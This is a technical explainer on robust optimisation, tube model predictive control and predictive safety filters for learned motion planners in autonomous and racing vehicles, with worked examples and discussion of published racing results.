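# Robust control and robust optimisation for safe learned motion planning in autonomous vehicles

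## Learned planners and guarantees against bounded uncertainty

An autonomous vehicle's motion planner is the software that picks its path and speed for the next few seconds. A learned planner does this wholly or partly with a model trained on recorded driving or by trial and error in simulation. Learned planners cope well with the variety of ordinary traffic, but their training does not prove that a particular choice is safe. Robust optimisation and robust control can supply such proofs. Both start from an uncertainty set, an explicit range of ways in which reality may differ from the designer's model, and look for a decision that keeps the vehicle within its limits for every member of that set.

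### How a learned planner picks a trajectory

For more than two decades, most engineers built driving software as a chain of modules. In the chain that Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, cameras, radar and laser scanners collect raw data, and localisation software finds the vehicle's position on a map. Perception software detects objects and estimates their speeds, and prediction software forecasts where they will go over several seconds. The planner then computes a trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides the planner's work into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour (such as a lane change) and computing the trajectory. Robust methods mostly apply to the trajectory step.

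When different teams tune modules separately, the modules can work poorly together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a perception module may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with planning. A prediction module may also produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. End-to-end systems address this by optimising all or most of the chain for the final driving behaviour.

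DrivoR, the planner that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues presented in *Driving on Registers* (2026), is a compact example of a learned planner. An image network compresses the pictures from four cameras into 64 vectors, 16 per camera. A second network combines these vectors with the car's own motion and its route command, and generates 64 candidate trajectories, each a list of future positions and headings. A third network scores the candidates, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Training corrects only the candidate closest to what the human driver did, which leaves the others free to cover alternatives. The scoring network is trained to reproduce the scores of an oracle, a program that grades any trajectory against the recorded scene.

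The grade has a simple form. Write $c$ for avoiding at-fault collisions, $r$ for staying on the drivable area, $t$ for keeping a safe time to collision, $p$ for progress and $m$ for comfort, each between 0 and 1. With the default weights the score is

$$S = c\,r\,\frac{5t+5p+2m}{12}.$$

The penalties multiply, so a certain collision ($c=0$) makes the total score zero. But a learned scorer only estimates $c$, and a candidate with a higher estimated collision risk can still win if it scores better elsewhere. Suppose candidate A has $c=0.99$ and $p=0.6$, candidate B has $c=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, and all other entries are 1. B wins by 0.91 to 0.83, although its estimated collision risk is five times as high. For a harder benchmark, Kirby and colleagues tuned the weights and raised $c$ to the tenth power. Under those weights, A wins by 0.73 to 0.57. The planner's trade-off between collision risk and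 other goals therefore depends on settings that its designers chose using validation data.

On NAVSIM-v1, a benchmark of recorded scenes in which other road users do not react, DrivoR scores 93.1 with the standard training data, and a human driver scores 94.8. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in which each action changes what the cameras show next, DrivoR averages 35.7, with 73.3 on the easy scenarios and 18.8 on the hard ones. The two scores measure different things, and DrivoR had no extra training on the HUGSIM scenes, so closing the loop does not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a near-human score on recorded scenes is weak evidence of safety. Computing time also matters, because one pass takes 110 ms on a data-centre processor, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3.3 m in that time.

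*SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles to form a fixed set of 262,144 candidate trajectories. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a model with 68 million parameters that works from the front camera and produces its trajectory by diffusion, which shapes random noise into a plausible output. KE:SAI acknowledges that such models learn shortcuts. In most recorded driving, the current speed predicts the future speed, so a model can lower its training loss by copying the current speed, and then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Models also steer towards the target points that mark the route, even when a point lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore withholds the speed and the target points during early training, so that the model has to learn from the images first.

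A single score per candidate can also hide a rare catastrophe behind a good average. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) keeps DrivoR's candidates but replaces its scorer. The new scorer evaluates each candidate under four learned future conditions and estimates a distribution of outcomes. It lowers a candidate's score when the worst fifth of that distribution lies far below the mean, or when the outcome varies widely across the four futures. The NAVSIM-v1 score rises from 93.1 to 94.2 and the HUGSIM score from 35.7 to 39.5. However, the four futures also come from a neural network, and no theorem guarantees that the actual future will resemble any of them.

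### A constraint that must hold for every value

Robust optimisation drops the sample of futures and works with a set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, give the general problem, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$\min_x f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,w)\le 0\ \text{ for every } w\in W.$$

The designer chooses the decision $x$ to minimise the cost $f$, and the constraint $g$ must hold for every value of the uncertain quantity $w$ in the uncertainty set $W$.

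Take a car that approaches a stationary queue 50 m ahead. The decision is its speed $v$, and faster is better as long as the car can stop in time. The uncertain quantity is the deceleration $a$ that the tyres can deliver, anywhere from 4 m/s² on a wet road to 8 m/s² on a dry one. Leaving reaction time aside, the constraint is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}-50\le 0\quad\text{for every } a\in[4,8].$$

An interval contains infinitely many values, so this is an infinite list of constraints. The left-hand side is largest when $a$ is smallest, so the whole list reduces to one inequality, $v^2/8\le 50$, or $v\le 20$ m/s (72 km/h). A designer who used the midpoint, 6 m/s², would allow 24.5 m/s, and the car would then need 75 m to stop on the wet road. The robust limit is lower than necessary on the dry road, where a car at 20 m/s stops in 25 m, and engineers call this loss of performance conservatism.

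The worst case is easy to find here because the constraint changes in only one direction as $a$ increases, but finding it is harder in general. Bertsimas and colleagues note that convex problems, which computers can otherwise solve efficiently, can become intractable when made robust. Linear problems remain manageable for most uncertainty sets of practical interest, which is one reason so many robust designs start from a linear model.

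When many quantities are uncertain, assuming that they all take their worst values at once can be far too pessimistic. A budget of uncertainty limits how many may do so. Suppose that 100 coefficients of a linear constraint are uncertain and the designer protects against any 30 of them reaching their extremes. If the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their nominal values, Bertsimas and Sim proved that the probability of violating the constraint is at most $e^{-30^2/(2\cdot 100)}$, or about 1.1%. However, independence rarely holds on roads, where a wet surface, for example, reduces the grip of all four tyres together.

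### The same demand on a feedback system

An autonomous vehicle chooses commands repeatedly as it moves, and each choice has to start from the errors left by earlier ones. Control engineers write this as $s_{k+1}=f(s_k,u_k,w_k)$, where $s_k$ is the state at step $k$ (position, heading, speed), $u_k$ is the command and $w_k$ is the disturbance, which covers everything the model leaves out, such as wind, a slope or an error in the tyre model. The designer chooses a rule that computes each command from the current state. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines robust control as the use of a fixed controller that guarantees stability for all disturbances within a bound the designer sets beforehand. Adaptive control instead keeps adjusting the controller to the conditions it meets.

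A small example shows why feedback helps. Let $e_k$ be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and let wind and camber push it sideways by at most 0.1 m per step:

$$e_{k+1}=e_k+u_k+w_k,\qquad |w_k|\le 0.1.$$

If the car replays a steering plan from before the drive without correcting it ($u_k=0$), a steady wind that pushes it 0.1 m per step carries it 5 m off line in 50 steps. A controller that measures the error and removes half of it at each step gives $e_{k+1}=0.5\,e_k+w_k$. The effect of each push then halves at every step, so a car that starts on the centre line never strays further than $0.1+0.05+0.025+\dots=0.2$ m. A controller that corrects by 2.1 times the error turns each error into a larger one on the other side, and steering delay causes this instability at smaller corrections.

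The H-infinity norm condenses this behaviour into one number. Take the energy of a signal to be the sum of its squares over time. Starting from zero error, the norm is the largest possible ratio between the size of the error and the size of the disturbance that causes it, with size as the square root of energy:

$$\|T\|_\infty=\sup_{w\ne 0}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k e_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}}.$$

It therefore measures the worst amplification of disturbance energy. In the lane example the norm is 2, so the energy can at most quadruple. The worst disturbance is a slow, steady push, which the loop doubles, whereas it reduces a push that changes sides at every step to two thirds of its size. H-infinity design searches for a controller that makes the norm small. The norm limits energy over the whole run rather than the largest error at any instant. The standard theory also assumes a linear model, but a sliding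 tyre or a steering rack at its stop is not linear.

Some model errors grow with the deviation they cause. For instance, a tyre model may become less accurate as the car strays, and the extra error then pushes the car further out. Under the small-gain condition, a feedback loop of two stable systems stays stable if the product of their gains is less than one, $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$. The lane controller has a gain of 2, so it tolerates any stable unmodelled effect whose gain from error to disturbance is less than one half.

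The interval from −0.2 m to 0.2 m in the example is an invariant set, a set of states in which a suitable controller can keep the vehicle forever. The controller here does so for any wind within its bound, because a car 0.2 m off the line will be at most $0.5\times0.2+0.1=0.2$ m off after the next step. A tube is a region of this kind around a whole planned trajectory, and it lets a planner reserve room for the disturbance in advance.

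Model predictive control (MPC) optimises a short sequence of future actions, applies the first and solves again at the next step. If the planning horizon is too short, the vehicle can reach a state where a collision is unavoidable before the planner detects the danger. At 20 m/s, a two-second plan reaches 40 m, while stopping under full braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 m. When a stationary queue first comes within reach of the plan, the vehicle can no longer stop in time. The optimisation still has a solution then, because full braking covers 32 m in two seconds and the plan ends before the impact. A few steps later, no admissible plan exists.

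Recursive feasibility means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at every later step. Designers usually obtain it by requiring each plan to end in an invariant set, such as standstill in a place clear of traffic. At the next step, the rest of the old plan, followed by staying in that set, is still a valid plan. If disturbances act on the car, designers must also tighten the constraints so that the old plan remains valid under the worst disturbance. A safety filter, which replaces a learned planner's unsafe proposals with safe actions, needs the same property because it can only fall back on a safe action while one exists.

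### What belongs in the set, and how strong the promise is

A planner faces uncertainty about the vehicle's own dynamics, other road users, and perception. Robust methods are best suited to uncertainty about the vehicle's dynamics, because engineers can measure mass, tyre grip and steering delay on a test track and put bounds on them.

The movements of other road users are harder to bound because people choose what to do and may react to the autonomous car. A bound based only on physical ability grows quickly. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 9 m after three seconds. That circle covers the width of an ordinary two-lane road, and a planner that must avoid all of it will often be unable to pass. Bounds based on traffic rules or predicted behaviour are much smaller, but they do not cover a pedestrian who unexpectedly runs into the road.

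Perception errors fit the bounded-uncertainty model worst. Brunke and colleagues assume that the controller has direct, if noisy, measurements of the state, and set aside the problem of estimating it. An uncertainty set can easily include a 0.2 m error in the position of a car ahead, but if the network misses a cyclist altogether, there is no small $w$ to bound. DrivoR goes from pixels to trajectories without an explicit list of objects in between, so it is unclear what one would bound. An attacker who deliberately alters a camera image exploits this lack of a clear bound.

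Guarantees differ in strength as well as in scope. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which the system always satisfies, from probabilistic constraints, which it satisfies with at least a stated probability, and soft constraints, which the design only encourages by penalising violations. The scores of DrivoR and RiSE-Drive only encourage safety. A probabilistic guarantee lets the designer leave out very unlikely cases, but it requires an assumption about how likely each disturbance is, and small risks add up over many plans. A planner that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour, so if each plan had a 99.9% chance of being safe, about 36 an hour would be unsafe. A worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities and holds for every disturbance in its set.

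The guarantee covers only conditions inside the uncertainty set. Brunke and colleagues write in their introduction that any safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. The proof for the braking car covered every deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s². On packed snow that allows 3 m/s², the same car, driving at the certified 20 m/s, reaches the queue still travelling at 10 m/s.

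## Tube model predictive control on a race car at 265 km/h

A race car's grip changes with the temperature, pressure and wear of its tyres, and with the asphalt, which differs between circuits and sometimes within a lap. *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing* (Wischnewski, 2023) describes how a team at the Technical University of Munich controlled such a car without an accurate model of its grip. In October 2021, the team won the first event of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a racing series for full-size driverless cars.

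In the team's software, a planner searches a graph of possible paths and passes the controller a rough trajectory and a corridor it considers free of obstacles. The controller then picks a smooth line inside the corridor. The planner is not learned, but the controller takes the corridor as given, so the same method could execute a learned planner's output.

### A vehicle model without tyres

A tyre produces sideways force when it points in a slightly different direction from the one in which it moves. The angle between the two is the slip angle $\alpha$. The force at first grows in proportion to the angle, then levels off and finally falls. Engineers often describe this curve with a formula named after Hans Pacejka, which has four coefficients:

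$$F_y=D\sin\bigl(C\arctan(B\alpha-E(B\alpha-\arctan B\alpha))\bigr).$$

$D$ is the largest force the tyre can transmit, and the other three coefficients set the shape of the curve. A straight line is accurate only up to about 30 to 50% of the largest force, so a racing controller that models its tyres needs the whole curve. But the coefficients shift with temperature and wear, and near the peak a small error in them can make an impossible manoeuvre look possible. Wischnewski's team found that such models needed a lot of manual retuning for each run.

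The Munich controller leaves the curve out and treats the car as a point mass that moves along a reference line. Let $d$ be the car's sideways distance from that line, $v$ its speed, $l$ its wheelbase, $\delta$ the steering angle and $\kappa$ the curvature of the line. If the car stays close to the line and points roughly along it, then

$$\ddot d=\frac{v^2}{l}\,\delta-\kappa v^2.$$

The first term is the lateral acceleration that the steering produces, and the second is the acceleration that the bend requires. If the controller commands the acceleration for the bend plus a correction $\Delta a$, the equation reduces to $\ddot d=\Delta a$, which is linear and contains no tyre coefficients.

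Tyres still limit what the controller may ask for, because braking and cornering draw on the same grip. In its simplest form the limit is a circle,

$$\left(\frac{a_x}{\bar a_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{a_y}{\bar a_y}\right)^2\le 1,$$

where $\bar a_x$ and $\bar a_y$ are the largest accelerations the car can reach along and across its direction of travel. A car that uses 80% of its cornering capacity has 60% of its braking capacity left.

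Fast inner feedback loops turn the requested acceleration into steering, throttle and brake commands. The lateral loop compares the requested acceleration with the measured one and adjusts the steering until they agree. The longitudinal loop does the same with throttle and brake, starting from rough maps of the engine and the brakes. The steering has to be precise because, with a 3 m wheelbase at 70 m/s, the formula above gives only 0.7 degrees of steering for 20 m/s². The software also corrects the measured accelerations for the banked turns at Las Vegas before using them, since at a banking angle of 20 degrees gravity pulls the car down the slope at 3.4 m/s².

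With these loops in place, the designer needs to know only the wheelbase, the weight and the rough engine and brake characteristics. The tube has to cover the disturbance the loops leave uncorrected, which is the difference between the requested and delivered acceleration.

### Deriving the tube

Let $x_k$ contain the car's sideways offset, its sideways speed and its deviation from the target speed at step $k$. Let $u_k$ be the requested accelerations and $w_k$ the disturbance. The linear model is

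$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+Ew_k.$$

Now split the state into a nominal part $z_k$, which is what would happen without disturbances, and an error $e_k=x_k-z_k$. The command is the planned command $\bar u_k$ plus a feedback correction, $u_k=\bar u_k-Ke_k$, where $K$ sets how strongly the car reacts to an error. Substituting this into the model gives two separate equations:

$$z_{k+1}=Az_k+B\bar u_k,\qquad e_{k+1}=(A-BK)e_k+Ew_k.$$

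The plan does not appear in the second equation, so the designer can bound the error before choosing a plan and then subtract that bound from the available space.

In one dimension this takes a few lines. Suppose that feedback leaves 80% of the error at each step and that the disturbance adds at most 0.05 m:

$$e_{k+1}=0.8\,e_k+w_k,\qquad |w_k|\le 0.05.$$

If the error is at most $r_k$ now, it is at most $r_{k+1}=0.8\,r_k+0.05$ at the next step. This error bound stops growing when $r=0.8\,r+0.05$, which gives a tube radius of $r=0.05/0.2=0.25$ m. If the corridor leaves 0.9 m of free space beside the reference line, the planned line may use 0.65 m of it. The real car then stays within the 0.9 m for any disturbance of at most 0.05 m. If the disturbance bound doubles to 0.1 m, the tube radius doubles to 0.5 m, leaving the planned line only 0.4 m.

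The tube does not have its full width from the start. Just after a measurement the error is zero (if the measurement is exact), and it takes time to build up:

| Steps ahead | Radius, bound 0.05 m | Usable space | Radius, bound 0.10 m | Usable space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 0.85 m | 0.10 m | 0.80 m |
| 2 | 0.09 m | 0.81 m | 0.18 m | 0.72 m |
| 5 | 0.17 m | 0.73 m | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
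| 10 | 0.22 m | 0.68 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| Limit | 0.25 m | 0.65 m | 0.50 m | 0.40 m |

The race car has three state variables, so an interval no longer suffices, and the Munich software describes the possible errors by an ellipsoid, $e^{\top}M^{-1}e\le 1$. At each step it transforms the ellipsoid with the feedback dynamics and adds the disturbance. The exact sum of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid, so the software takes a somewhat larger one that contains it, which adds a little conservatism. A limit of the form $h^{\top}x\le g$, such as the edge of the corridor, then becomes

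$$h^{\top}z+\sqrt{h^{\top}Mh}\le g.$$

The square root is the most that any error in the ellipsoid can push the car towards that limit, and it serves the same purpose as the 0.25 m above. The software computes it before the optimisation starts, so the tube does not make the optimisation problem larger.

The plan must also reserve some control input for the feedback. In the one-dimensional example, a car 0.25 m off line needs a correction of 0.05 m per step if the error would otherwise persist, and a plan that already used all the steering would leave none for that correction. On the race car, the tightened limits therefore reserve some acceleration as well as some space.

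According to Wischnewski, the controller still uses the full corridor for the next 0.5 to 1 s but keeps a distance from its edges 1.5 to 2.5 s ahead. This distance matters because the Munich cost function is nearly flat inside the corridor, which leaves the controller free to choose a smooth line close to the edge, where even a small prediction error would take the car out of the corridor. An ordinary tracking controller penalises every deviation from the reference, which holds the car near the middle.

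### The race and the choice of bound

The controller drove a car against another driverless car at the Las Vegas Motor Speedway, in a race that included overtaking. Wischnewski, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *A Tube-MPC Approach to Autonomous Multi-Vehicle Racing on High-Speed Ovals*, report a top speed of 265 km/h and lateral accelerations of up to 21 m/s². An ordinary car reaches about 8 to 10 m/s².

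The evidence that the tube itself helped comes from simulation. On a simulator with a detailed vehicle model, the tube controller kept to its limits much better at a given lap time than the same kind of MPC without a tube. It also did better than a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback law that does not handle limits explicitly. Equal lap times matter here because any controller can stay within its limits by driving slowly. In a second simulation study, the point-mass controller with a tube also outperformed an MPC with a nonlinear tyre model but no tube. Wischnewski attributes this to errors in the tyre model that the MPC without a tube did not allow for.

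The team represented tyre wear, wind, steering play and other disturbances as one unknown acceleration, and treated the bound on its size as a tuning parameter rather than adding up the separate effects. Wischnewski calls this bound a "risk-equivalent parameter". A larger value makes the car leave more room and drive less aggressively. This is practical because a driver or engineer can see the effect of the number directly. However, choosing the bound for good driving behaviour changes what the guarantee means, because the proof then gives little indication of how often real disturbances will exceed the bound.

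The optimisation on the real car also uses soft constraints. If the planner suddenly changes the trajectory or an actuator weakens, there may be no plan that respects every tightened limit. A solver with hard limits would then return nothing, so the software allows violations but penalises them heavily. If the linear penalty is large enough, the soft problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. When it has none, the penalty can dominate the calculation and produce abrupt commands that destabilise the car further. Wischnewski therefore does not claim that the theoretical guarantee of recursive feasibility holds on the real car.

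The final at Las Vegas ended with a failure of this sort. The PoliMOVE car had just passed the Munich car on the outside when the Munich perception software reported an obstacle that did not exist. The Munich car swerved right, and 0.7 s later it began a hard correction to the left, which overloaded the rear tyres, and the car spun at 250 km/h. A human driver would have steered against the spin, but the controller did so too late because it used only position and lateral acceleration and ignored the yaw rate, the speed at which the car rotates.

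The tube covered neither cause of the spin. It limits how far the car strays from its plan inside a given corridor, but the false detection changed the target. Once the rear slides out, the car stops behaving like a point mass whose acceleration follows the command, so the error equation above no longer holds. Wischnewski suggests adding yaw rate and the car's slip angle to the inner loops.

### Learning the bound while driving

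A single disturbance bound for all conditions would be very conservative on public roads. Wischnewski notes that a car with one fixed setting would have to drive in sunshine as if a thunderstorm could start at any moment. He therefore added two estimators, one to reduce the disturbance and one to measure what remains.

The first estimator deals with errors that repeat. The inner loop starts from a feedforward steering angle, the angle that should produce the requested acceleration before any feedback acts. If the steering is slightly misaligned, or if the car turns less than the simple formula predicts (understeer), the feedback has to add the same correction in every similar corner. A least-squares estimator learns this correction as

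$$\Delta\delta=b_0+b_1a_y^3,$$

where $a_y$ is the requested lateral acceleration, $b_0$ captures the misalignment and $b_1$ the understeer. The next time the car needs a similar acceleration, the feedforward already contains most of the correction.

Gusts of wind and play in the steering rack do not repeat in this way, and the second estimator measures their combined effect. It estimates the 90% quantile of the remaining acceleration error, the value that 90% of the measured errors do not exceed. In its simplest form, such an estimator raises its estimate $q$ by $0.9\eta$ whenever an error exceeds $q$ and lowers it by $0.1\eta$ otherwise, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The increases and decreases balance when one error in ten exceeds $q$, whatever the distribution of the errors. Wischnewski's version uses batches of data and a 60 s sliding window, and the tube calculation uses the result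 as its new disturbance bound.

He prefers this to Gaussian process regression, a popular method that predicts a value and its uncertainty. In the standard form of the method, the uncertainty depends on where the data points lie and on a noise level that the designer sets beforehand, but not on the size of the actual prediction errors. If the designer sets the noise level too low, the tube will be too narrow however much data the car collects.

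Wischnewski tested the combination only in simulation, over 40 laps of the Modena circuit. He gave the simulated car a steering offset of 0.01 rad, 30% less grip at the front and 20% more at the rear. The estimated acceleration uncertainty fell from 11.5% to 9% of the acceleration limit, and the lap time fell from 77.8 s to 76.5 s. Most of the gain came within about ten laps. In a linear tube with fixed feedback, the margin scales with the bound, so the part of the margin due to this disturbance shrinks by about 22%. In the one-dimensional example, the radius would fall from 0.25 m to 0.20 m.

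The remaining 9% is large compared with the 2.5 points that learning removed. A formula with two coefficients cannot describe effects such as how quickly the steering responds. Wischnewski concludes from his track tests that the fast inner loops mattered more for overall performance than either learning method he tried. The other learning method did run on a real car, the Roborace DevBot 2.0. It adjusted the planner's grip value after every lap while keeping wheel slip, the balance between front and rear slip, and the lateral error below set limits. It needs a complete lap for each update, so it suits qualifying laps better than traffic.

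The 90% quantile also weakens the worst-case guarantee, because the proof requires every disturbance to lie within the bound and, by design, about one in ten does not. In the Modena simulation, errors before learning ranged from 2% to 20%, while the tube allowed for 11.5%.

A single excess does little harm. If the error in the one-dimensional example is already 0.25 m, one disturbance of 0.1 m raises it to 0.30 m, after which it shrinks again. But if the disturbance stays at 0.1 m, the error approaches 0.5 m, twice the width of the tube. The harm therefore depends on whether the excesses come in clusters. On a race track they probably do, because the same corner tends to cause the same error for its whole length. The quantile does not show whether excesses cluster, so using it gives neither a worst-case guarantee nor a 90% guarantee for the whole trajectory. The latter would require a model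 of how successive errors depend on each other.

The bound also lags behind changes in conditions. A reliable estimate takes several thousand samples, or 30 to 60 s of driving at 100 samples per second, during which a car at 70 m/s covers 2.1 to 4.2 km. The estimator can follow a slow drift in tyre temperature, but it will not widen the tube in time for a sudden wet patch.

### Tubes that depend on how the car is driving

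In a fast, hard corner, an error in the tyre forces has a much larger effect than on a gentle straight. A tube with one fixed disturbance bound ignores this difference. Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, make the size of the tube depend on the driving state. They return to a nonlinear model with a Pacejka tyre curve and describe the tube by a single number $\sigma$, which changes over time:

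$$\dot\sigma=-\rho\,\sigma+f(x,u).$$

The first term shrinks the tube and the second widens it. The rate $\rho$ comes from contraction analysis, which studies how quickly neighbouring trajectories converge under feedback. The analysis measures the distance between trajectories with a matrix that changes with the state, because how serious a metre of offset or a given yaw rate is depends on speed. Bongard and colleagues could not find a constant matrix that worked for their model.

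The function $f$ is the largest push the assumed uncertainties can produce at the current speed, yaw rate, steering and throttle. If these stay constant, the tube settles at $f/\rho$, as the one-dimensional tube settled at $0.05/0.2$. Every limit $h(x,u)\le 0$ becomes $h(x,u)+c\,\sigma\le 0$, with a fixed factor $c$ for each limit. Because $\sigma$ is part of the optimisation, slowing down reduces $f$, which narrows the tube and shrinks the margins. The optimiser can therefore trade speed against margin in one calculation, which needs one extra state.

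The uncertainty set covers errors of up to ±2.5% in peak tyre force and forces of up to 150 N on the car. Bongard and colleagues kept it narrow to avoid excessive conservatism. They then simulated a car on the Yas Marina circuit under conditions outside the set: three of the tyre coefficients were 5% too low, the fourth was 5% too high, and a constant 200 N force acted on the car both lengthwise and sideways. The controller with the tube violated no limits. Without the tube, the optimisation often found no valid solution, and the car exceeded its path and acceleration limits. In another test, the rear tyres lost half their maximum force on a short stretch of the first corner. The car spun without the tube but recovered with it.

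Part of this advantage arose because the controller with the tube entered the slippery stretch more slowly. A controller without a tube might also have recovered with a lower speed limit, and the test does not separate the effect of the tube from that of the lower speed. The proof also has a gap. Bongard and colleagues computed the matrix for a simplified model with polynomial approximations, and could prove only a small contraction rate for all states. They then checked the rate on many simulated trajectories, including extreme ones, reasoning that some combinations of states do not occur in practice. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it makes the width of the tube depend partly on which trajectories the designers simulated.

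Bongard, Jank and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks*, combine the same kind of tube with a model of slopes and crests. They tested it in a more detailed simulation of the Monza circuit at up to 255 km/h. At the first Lesmo corner the road slopes down and then levels out, which presses the car onto the road and raises the load on its tyres. The controller that included this effect stayed closer to its path than two versions that left it out, and it remained stable at higher acceleration limits. These tests compare vehicle models and do not show what the tube contributes, but they support the general point that the tube needs to reserve less space when the model is closer to the real car.

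*CAPE* (2026) simplifies further by not propagating a set of errors. Its racing controller measures the current mismatch $r_k$ between predicted and estimated motion and sets the margin from the track edge to $m_k=m_0+\gamma r_k$. It caps $r_k$ to keep the margin from growing so large that the optimisation has no valid plan. However, the cap also stops the margin from growing when the model is least accurate, which is when a worst-case design would require a larger one.

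### The same speed without a tube

In *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing*, Jardali, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) report a run at Las Vegas with a newer car from the same series. Their controller, which has no tube, reached 163.1 mph (262 km/h) and completed 12 fast laps. It steers with a linear model whose coefficients it updates for speed, curvature and banking. The optimisation limits only the steering angle and how fast it changes, so it has no track-edge limit for a tube to tighten. A separate controller handles the speed, and a simple geometric steering method runs in the background in case the optimisation fails.

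The result shows that a car can be stable at this speed without a tube. The team instead put the safety margin into the racing line, which it planned with large distances from the track boundaries. In the run, the sideways error grew roughly in proportion to speed, and the team used this relation to anticipate the error at racing speed. Like a tube, these distances provide a margin for disturbances, which the team worked out by hand from measured errors before the race.

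On the fastest lap, the car was up to 1.6 m from its line. Most of this error was a steady offset to the left, with a mean of about 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.38 m. Jardali and colleagues attribute the offset to a misaligned steering system, the uneven weight distribution of a car built for ovals, or both. A tube would have reserved space for such an offset without removing it. Feedback on measured acceleration, as in the Munich inner loops, would probably have removed much of it, so a tube around the remaining error could have been far narrower.

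The tube's size also depends heavily on the chosen error bound. At high speed, the model's one-step prediction error usually stayed below about 0.06 m, but it reached 0.14 m under hard acceleration. With the 80% feedback factor from the earlier example, these bounds would give tube radii of 0.3 m and 0.7 m. A worst-case guarantee requires the larger radius, which takes up more than twice as much space on every lap even though the largest errors last only a moment.

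On an empty track with a fixed line, a generous margin drawn by hand can do the same job as a tube, and it is easier to check. A tube becomes useful when the free space changes during the drive. The Munich planner redrew its corridor several times a second around a moving opponent. A margin chosen before the race could have blocked an overtaking manoeuvre or left too little room for it. A tube adapts the plan to each new corridor and keeps the nearest part of it almost fully usable. Jardali and colleagues write that their tracking error was acceptable for a car alone on the track but may be unsuitable near other cars. With the 0.9 m of free space in the example, an error of 1.6 m would have caused a collision.

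## Two supervisors for a learned driver

The Munich controller drives the car itself and needs only a corridor from the planner. In other learned systems, one neural network outputs the steering and throttle commands directly, without a separate controller. Engineers can still place a supervisor between such a learned driver and the car to check each command and change it where necessary. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides this kind of safety filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback controller, and a rule for when and how the fallback intervenes.

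Researchers in Zurich and Budapest have each tested a different kind of supervisor on small cars. The Zurich supervisor is a filter that passes on the learned driver's command as long as a safe plan could follow it. The Budapest supervisor starts from a robust controller's command and lets the learned driver deviate from it by a limited amount.

### The nearest command that leaves a safe plan

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, turn MPC into a filter by changing its objective. Ordinary MPC looks for the plan that performs a task best. The filter looks for any safe plan whose first command $u_0$ is as close as possible to the driver's command $u_d$:

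$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_d-u_0\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x(k),\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S_f.$$

Here $x(k)$ is the car's current state, and $f$ is a vehicle model with a simplified Pacejka tyre curve. The set $X$ keeps both front corners of the car inside the track, and $U$ contains the commands the car can execute. The last condition requires the plan to end in a known safe set $S_f$. If a safe plan can begin with the driver's command, the minimum is zero and the car executes the command unchanged. Otherwise it executes the closest command that can begin a safe plan. Tearle and colleagues also add a small penalty on changes in the commands, because the car could otherwise switch rapidly between the driver's command and the filter's near the edge of the track.

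The filter plans 60 steps ahead at 80 steps per second, which covers only 0.75 s. After that, safety depends on the set $S_f$, which contains states close to the centre line from which a simple linear controller can keep the car on the track. Tearle and colleagues computed one ellipsoid of such states for 21 road curvatures. They then searched 1,000 times, from random starting points, for a state from which the nonlinear model would leave the ellipsoid, and found none. Such a search can miss the worst case, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof. The ellipsoid is also invariant only while the curvature stays constant, so the guarantee does not strictly hold where a straight meets a bend.

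*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a backup for steps at which the optimisation has no solution. Suppose the filter finds a full 60-step plan at one step but none at the next. It then looks for a 59-step plan, which must exist if the model is exact, because the last 59 steps of the old plan still lead into the safe set. If the filter still finds no full plan at later steps, it looks for a plan of 58 steps, then 57, and so on. After 60 steps the car has reached the safe set, and the controller for that set takes over.

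Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version for inexact models, which tightens the constraints and keeps the real state inside a growing tube around the plan with a chosen probability. They tested it on a simulated pendulum. The filter on the Zurich car uses the version without disturbances. Tearle and colleagues turned the track limits and the safe set into soft constraints, as the Munich team did with its limits, so that the solver always returns a command. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) improves on plain softening by adding a recovery mechanism designed to steer the system back to states from which the filter again has a solution.

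The test car was a 1:28 scale remote-controlled model on a track 0.80 m wide, and a motion-capture system measured its position. Scaled up to a full-size car, the track would be 22 m wide, which is generous. A person first drove the car with a joystick, sensibly at the start and then with deliberate mistakes, failing to turn into corners or swerving towards the wall. The filter passed on the sensible commands almost unchanged, corrected steering and throttle during the mistakes, and kept the car on the track for the whole lap.

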